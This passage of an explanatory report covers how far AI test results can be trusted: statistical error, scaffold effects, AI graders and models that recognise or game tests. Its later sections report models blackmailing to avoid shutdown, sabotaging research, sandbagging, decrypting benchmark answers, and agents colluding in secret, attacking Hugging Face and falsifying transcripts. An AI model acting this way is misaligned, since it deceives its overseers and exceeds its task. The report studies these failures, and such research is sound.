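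The leading models in that round met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but that does not mean they could do 65% of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that the models may have met the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch's tests also have weaknesses. The October round had so few tasks that the 17-point gap could come from two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other failed completely. The section "How certain is a test result?" discusses such small samples. Epoch also chose the tasks and set the standard, so another employer might rank the models differently. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. The finding that models failed every task therefore depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept.

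### Do biology scores predict harm?

A model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little use to a novice who wants to make a virus. Uplift studies test more directly whether a model helps a novice, but their results can differ greatly between tasks done on a screen and tasks done in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered biology questions on computers. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, their average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

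The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a different team from the one at Epoch, found no such gain. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. It includes the effect experts predicted before the trial, a ratio of 2.25 (27% success with AI against 12% without). But it excludes a ratio of 3.4, roughly what the computer-based study found (17% against 5%). AI therefore probably helped less in the laboratory than in the computer-based study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks.

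AI seemed more helpful on one laboratory task, growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. Chance could explain the difference, and people who used the models more did no better at this task than people who used them less.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on participants' own estimates, such as Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2.

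The trial's models were already dated when the results came out six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools designed for biology make far fewer of the errors in DNA sequences that held participants back. Better models may have removed that obstacle without making it much easier for a novice to handle cells. Measuring how much difference this makes would require a new trial.

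Question sets can still help to rule out a danger. A model that can't answer basic questions about a pathogen is unlikely to be much help in making it, provided the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A high score is much less informative, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers. Leading models already outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, so their scores on these benchmarks no longer provide much reassurance. A developer that wants to show that its best model gives novices little help needs other evidence, such as a new uplift study.

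### What benchmarks are good for

The main advantages of benchmarks are that they are cheap and easy to repeat. Kelly and colleagues collected 58,752 answers from 18 models and had another model grade them, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks. When a new model comes out, a tester can rerun the benchmark and compare the results, while a trial needs new participants.

Automatic grading needs checking. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that the first had marked wrong, and it marked about 3% of them as possibly acceptable. The team did not report a similar check of the answers marked right, so some wrong answers may have been marked right.

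Benchmarks also often track general ability, at least when the differences are large. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of office and other digital work. They expected models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but warned that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

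One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animations. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as that of the professional who was paid for it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the rise to 15.8% may have come from better scaffolds, which the center introduced along with the newer models. Even so, the overall increase is far too large to attribute to faulty answer keys or memorised answers, and scores on conventional benchmarks rose over the same period.

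This is compatible with Epoch's finding that two models with similar index scores differed by 17 points at real work. A much more capable model will usually score higher on almost any reasonable benchmark, but when two models are close, their order can depend on which tasks the benchmark includes, how many of its answer keys are wrong and what was in the models' training data. A large jump in scores is therefore a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly, but a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is more useful or more dangerous than another.

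## How certain is a test result?

A published score is an estimate, and its margin of error is often larger than the difference between scores that a reader wants to interpret. Testers can ask only a sample of the possible questions, models may answer the same question differently on another try, and graders make mistakes. Statistical methods can estimate the size of all these errors. But the set-up of a test can affect the score more than they do, and the usual margins of error do not cover it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one set of surrounding software and 70.3% with another.

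### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 70%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the model's true average on such questions. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the score and *n* is the number of independent questions. For this model, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), which is about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points, on either side of the score, from 63.6% to 76.4%. If a tester calculated intervals this way for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

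Miller (2024) derives this and several related formulas for AI tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The formulas assume that the questions are a random draw from a much larger set that nobody has written down, so they apply to what NIST's statistical guidance calls generalised accuracy.

Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness in the model's own answers. That randomness can make two runs of one model differ by more than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing test results. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited repetition would only reduce this to about 6.6 points, because the test would still have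 only 198 questions.

Some testers try to remove the randomness by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against this. The model would then always get a question right if it previously had a 60% chance of doing so, and always get it wrong if it had a 40% chance. Results would vary more from question to question, and in one of Miller's examples this triples the part of the variance that repeating the questions can't remove.

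### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error gives too small a figure when questions depend on each other. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, with each group about the same passage of text, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of questions by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 200 questions carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The standard error rises to 5.6 points, and the 95% interval widens to about 11 points either way.

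The size of the adjustment varies a lot between real benchmarks, so testers have to measure it. Miller did this for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, which makes the test about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

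A huge number of trials can give a false sense of precision when many of them share a source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pooled 1.62 million trials, all built from ten places where the researchers injected a signal into a model. It reports one set of confidence intervals that treats the trials as independent and a more conservative set that resamples the ten places. The main comparisons held up under both. Programming benchmarks need similar care, since the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects.

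### Comparing two models

Suppose model A answers 150 of the 200 questions correctly and model B answers 140, a gap of 5 percentage points. If a tester treats the two scores as separate measurements, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3.7 to 13.7 points, so B could still be the better model.

But both models answered the same questions, so the tester can compare them question by question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If both were right on 136 questions, only A on 14, and only B on 4, the interval shrinks to between 0.9 and 9.1 points. This method, called a paired comparison, usually gives a more precise answer because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

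A reader can estimate the paired error from published figures, but only by knowing the correlation *r* between the two models' results:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 1.5, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, with a standard error of 2.0. The 95% interval for the 4.1-point gap depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated across questions. It runs from −0.8 to 9.0 if the correlation is 0, and from 0.6 to 7.6 if it is 0.5. Only the first interval includes zero, so the scores and standard errors are not enough to tell which model did better on questions of this kind.

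*PaperCritic* (2026) provides a real example of pairing changing a conclusion. The researchers trained a small model to judge whether scientific papers are sound and tested it on 100 papers. It scored 45.1 on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, with an interval from 39.2 to 50.8. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1, with an interval from 34.1 to 44.1. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the 6.0-point gap runs from 0.3 to 11.8, which excludes zero. The small model led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by almost as much, 5.8 points, but the interval for that gap runs from −0.75 to 12.6, which includes zero. Only the first lead counts as statistically significant, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

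The team compared its model with five others and did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. Each additional comparison raises the chance of a false finding. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, at least one pair would show a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six openly available models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about how they rank need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

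Small tests can reliably detect only large differences. In November, Epoch AI found a 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from its own work. Suppose a test found the same gap on 11 tasks, the number in Epoch's October round, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. The 95% interval would run from about −3 to 37 points. Miller estimates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, under fairly favourable assumptions.

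### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for events that testers hope never to see, such as a model giving usable instructions for a weapon. If none occurs in 300 trials, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A tester can instead ask how high the true failure rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

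If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even if a test shows that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a widely used product could still give many harmful answers. If a product received ten million dangerous requests a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 harmful answers, while a rate of one in a million would mean ten. Showing a rate that low takes millions of trials. Software can send that many short prompts if graders can keep up, but a test that needs a human expert or a long agent run can't be repeated nearly as often. Even 58,752 trials without a failure, the number of answers that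 Kelly and colleagues collected for Humanity's First Exam, would give an upper bound of only about 1 in 20,000.

These bounds also require independent trials. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten kinds of jailbreak, each tried 30 times, and each kind either always works on this model or never does. The tester has then in effect run only ten trials. If no jailbreak works, the upper bound is about 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

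### Many attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 87%

A safeguard that blocks 98% of attempts is therefore weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If the company reliably banned people after ten attempts, their chance of getting through at least once would fall to about 18%, so monitoring accounts can help as much as improving the filter. However, someone who opens a new account gets another ten attempts.

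The 87% figure can be far too high. A 2% average might mean that 2% of requests always get through and the rest never do. Someone who repeated one request 100 times would then have only a 2% chance of getting it through. Models show patterns like this on ordinary questions, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Humanity's First Exam.

It can also be too low, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. Also, once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it without making 99 failed attempts first.

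A tester can measure repeated attempts directly, which an average success rate per attempt does not do. For each harmful goal, the tester could give attackers 100 attempts, let them adapt, and report how many goals they achieved. The report would also need to include how many different methods the attackers used and how often the product would have banned them.

### How the set-up moves a score

All these calculations describe the model in one set-up. They do not measure what it could do with better prompts, more computing power or different tools, which is the problem of elicitation.

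ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. Its score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

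| Model | Standard set-up | Other set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% with two settings changed; 95.35% with the Schema scaffold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% adapted |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% adapted |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output text.

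In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further with a scaffold called Schema. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% this way without any change to its weights. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. If a game were equally likely to score 60 or 80 on each run, this rule would raise its expected score from 70 to 75. An effect of that size can't explain most of an 82-point increase.

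The benefit of more computing power depended on the scaffold, the software used to run the model. With the standard software, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted software, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Higher spending also didn't reliably indicate more reasoning effort. With the standard software, the low-reasoning run cost about $38,000, more than the roughly $26,000 for the maximum-reasoning run.

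Giving a model tools changes both its score and what the test measures. Using another scaffold that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then one to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can also bring out abilities that prompts miss. After training for its one task, the small model in *PaperCritic* outscored Claude Opus 5. This is a reason not to judge a specialised danger from general-purpose models alone, although comparing two different models doesn't show how much the training added. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a test of the risk from stolen or downloaded weights should include fine-tuning.

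The set-up can even reverse the ranking of two models. With the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 80% to 70%, but ARC Prize's results table has GPT-6.2 ahead by 100% to 97.7%. The same table lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6, a score from the standard set-up, and 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the score from the adapted set-up. Comparing those two rows gives a 92-point improvement in under two months, but with the standard set-up for both models, the improvement was about 55 points.

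In its July post, OpenAI recommended tests that use the same settings as its own products. ARC Prize responded that leaving out each company's special settings makes the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both are right about different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer its own software, but the higher score is more relevant for judging danger, because a criminal has no reason to use the standard set-up. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that quoting only the 99.9% score in publicity hides how much the surrounding software contributed.

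### Safety margins below a threshold

A test may miss some of a model's ability, so a developer can act before the score reaches a threshold. The gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold is a safety margin. It has to cover statistical error and the gains others might get from better elicitation.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and the model completes 40%. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 47%, so sampling error alone would not put the model over the threshold. If the company thinks better tools could add 10 points, the upper end rises to 57%, just below the threshold. If they could add 25 points, the difference between OpenAI's two settings on ARC-AGI-3, it rises to 72%, well above the threshold. In that case, the company should strengthen its safeguards or test again with better tools before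 relying on the 40% score.

The allowance for elicitation is mostly a judgement, but a company can base it on experience. It could rerun its older models with the latest scaffolds and measure how much their scores rise. The company would also need to allow for scaffolds that appear before its next test. GPT-5.6 entered ARC Prize's results on 9 July 2026, and both higher scores in the table appeared by the end of that month.

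No reasonable margin would have covered the 82-point rise with Schema. A margin can make up for the last few points that a careful tester misses, but not for a weak set-up. Weapons tests may leave less room for such jumps than puzzle games do, especially when the work is physical, but this may not apply to hacking, which takes place entirely on computers. A margin also needs a numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot measure one from thresholds that companies describe only in words, such as Anthropic's CB-2. Deliberate underperformance could make a margin useless (see "Can a test be trusted when the model recognises or games it?").

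### Errors by AI graders

Testers often use another AI model to grade long answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grader is biased, running more trials makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that statisticians published in 1978. For a test of harmful replies, it works like this:

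corrected rate = (*f* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *f* is the share of replies that the grader flags as harmful. The specificity, *q*₀, is the share of harmless replies that the grader passes, and the sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of harmful replies that it flags. The tester estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have also graded.

Suppose a grader with a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 90% flags 30 of 1,000 replies as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful replies is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Roughly 20 of the 30 flags are false alarms, because nearly all the replies are harmless and the grader wrongly flags 2% of those.

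When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected failure rate a lot. If the tester estimated the specificity from 500 harmless replies, the estimate's 95% interval would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. Within that range, the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2.5%. It would often be better to have people check all 30 flagged replies, along with a sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

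A test that finds no failures also needs adjusting for the ones the grader misses. If the grader flags nothing in 300 trials but catches only half of harmful replies, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 2%, twice what it would be if the grader caught them all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on calibrating an imperfect AI grader to certify that the failure rate is below a set limit.

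*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes other ways the correction can fail. The calibration set may be too small or unlike the replies in the test. A poor grader makes *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 small, so dividing by it magnifies every error. In the paper's biology tests, the diagnostics could identify an unreliable comparison but not fix it.

Using one calibration for several models is also risky, since a grader's accuracy may vary with their writing styles. Suppose two models both answer 80% of questions correctly, and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of each model's wrong answers. If it accepts 95% of the first model's correct answers but only 90% of the second's, it will report scores of 78% and 74%, a 4-point gap caused entirely by the grader.

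### How often do published results include uncertainty?

Miller wrote in November 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests. The main exception he named was Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, but its intervals for reading tests were likely too narrow because they ignored the grouping of questions, and some others were probably too wide. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, which run up to 2024, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

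Practice since then looks mixed. CAISI published standard errors for its GLM-5.2 scores in July 2026, and *PaperCritic* reported paired intervals in November. But ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra gives scores and costs without error bars, and in July *evalci* still described the field as largely reporting scores without them. Free software can now do the calculations, so a lack of tools is not a good reason to omit them.

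Error bars can mislead when testers calculate them badly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. For a test with a published margin of error of 6.4 points, an understatement of that size would mean the correct margin is between about 11 and 16 points.

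## Can a test be trusted when the model recognises or games it?

A model that recognises a test may act differently in real use, and a model that finds a shortcut can earn a high score without doing the task. Leading models do both often enough that testers can't take a score at face value. But recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Six OpenAI models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, which the company's researchers had not expected.

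Four problems can distort a result, and each needs its own evidence.

| Problem | How testers look for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test (evaluation awareness) | Ask the model to sort tests from real conversations, read its reasoning, or examine its internal activity | The model sorts them no better than chance, and its internal activity doesn't separate them either |
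| Behaving differently because of it | Change what the model believes about the test but keep the task the same | The model behaves the same way whatever it believes, and the same way in real use |
| Deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) | Look for reasoning about holding back, and check whether brief training on similar tasks makes the score jump | Neither sign appears, and the model does equally well where it has no reason to hold back |
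| Earning a score without doing the task | Read the transcripts and try the finished work on new inputs | The work also holds up in conditions the test didn't include |

A model may say that a situation looks like a test without changing its behaviour. An agent may also cheat on work it takes to be real.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

In 2025 Needham and co-authors showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, and then revises the method.

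Li and colleagues used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They compiled 20 questions, four from the earlier study and 16 new ones, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best showed its ability to tell tests from real use. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the study includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

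The method affects these scores considerably. A set of questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed to the judges. All the judges found Claude's conversations more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, so they were partly reacting to writing style.

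Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to detect whether the model is reading a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could do this for all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a probe might be detecting something that tends to accompany tests, such as tidy formatting, and its success doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

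Written reasoning is easier to check but less complete. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from openly mentioning a test in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also describes Anthropic's Mythos acting on its awareness of a test without showing that awareness in its written reasoning. A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

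A model that is poor at telling tests from real use could still hide bad behaviour. It could behave well in doubtful cases and misbehave only in those that looked most clearly real.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour by using interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. In its automated audits, an investigator with these tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

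These figures appear in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This gap is serious because the audit may still be a good guide to real use if the 43% consists mostly of small choices, but it is misleading if awareness stopped the model from doing something dangerous.

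Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give more direct evidence. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed some of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. So some of its good behaviour in the original tests probably depended on recognising them as tests. But a model less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to trick, so the experiment can't show exactly how much awareness mattered.

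*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the test's purpose changed the rate a lot, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

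The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that wrongly treats a test as a measure of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would obey in real use. Its poor result could then reflect a misunderstanding specific to the test.

A small experiment on Anthropic's models seems to conflict with this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

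The two findings may be compatible, because the added line both announces a test and hints at its purpose. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls the result very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test with obvious clues could understate Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that deliberately underperformed on a test of weapons-related capabilities could stay below the threshold at which its developer would strengthen safeguards. Li and colleagues cite 2025 research showing that language models can underperform strategically, but this finding doesn't show how often they do it without being asked.

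Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, but the same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

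METR's conclusion depends on how accurately the model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. Brief fine-tuning is a useful second check. If a model fails a set of tasks but does well after training on a few similar ones, too few to teach it the skill, it probably had the ability already. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the training examples may have been badly chosen.

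### Scores without the work

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests even though it had stopped storing data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up. Nobody had written down that the database must store whatever users gave it, and a test with unpredictable data would have exposed the fault.

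Models can also seek out a test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which public web research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Keeping the answers out of its training data would not have prevented this, because the model obtained them during the test.

### Training towards the test

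A developer can also undermine a test by training a model on cases that resemble it, as Anthropic's experience shows. In 2025 the company found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

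| Training material | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | Close to zero |

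The two best methods produced almost the same test score, so the scores alone could not show which model behaved better outside the test. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in an audit of this kind, even though its training looked much less like the test.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

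Anthropic used the dilemmas to train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic declined to report Haiku 4.5's full results on the three scenarios because both models had shown many clear signs of recognising them. Training on similar dilemmas may have made the scenarios easier to recognise, but so may other parts of the training.

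Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on mid-sized and small Claude models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios. They also used the same three scenarios to compare many sets of training data. Choosing the best-scoring set this way is a mild form of fitting the test, which makes the separate audits especially important.

### The July 2026 break-in

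On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must use a given flaw to break into a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

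About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked rather than steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The agents already had a way to produce the required proof of success without the intended break-in, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so this simpler form of cheating would have worked. As in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments, what the agents believed about the test strongly affected what they did.

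Agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, and the falsification was always small in scale.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small share of the relevant activity. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

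Scores from such a run would be very hard to interpret. An agent might succeed by using another's work, or fail because its task was impossible. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so their scores could understate their ability. The runs also influenced one another, so a tester could not treat them as independent trials.

### Keeping a test contained

The attack shows that a tester has to keep agents apart from each other as well as from the outside world. According to METR, the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed that danger.

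Faulty tasks were a safety problem too, because they gave agents a reason to cheat. Testers can't always tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable, but they could give credit to an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible. They could also watch the run as it happens. More than two days passed between the first messages on the main board and the start of the attack, enough time for someone watching to have stopped the agents.

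Strict containment, however, may make a test easier to recognise and less like the conditions it is supposed to represent, because agents at work often use the internet and shared software. A tester can supply copies of websites and services, but convincing copies take effort to build, and some tasks depend on the live web.

### Making tests more realistic

OpenAI's main method is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that the company's researchers take conversations from a recent product, remove identifying details, keep the opening and have the new model continue from there. OpenAI reports in *Deployment Simulation* that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly. To check the method, it registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in real use.

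Replaying conversations works only for behaviour that is fairly common. If a model did something dangerous once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model has new abilities. The replays may still contain clues that they are tests, since Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

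OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations because the conversations are private. These evaluators have to use public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that testers need data from real use to check any measure of evaluation awareness, but they run tests before release because they don't yet have that data.

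Developers can also build tests from real failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. The company found that improving the model's performance on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This worked better than Anthropic's invented dilemmas, perhaps because OpenAI's cases came from the model's actual work.

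### Hiding tests and reading transcripts

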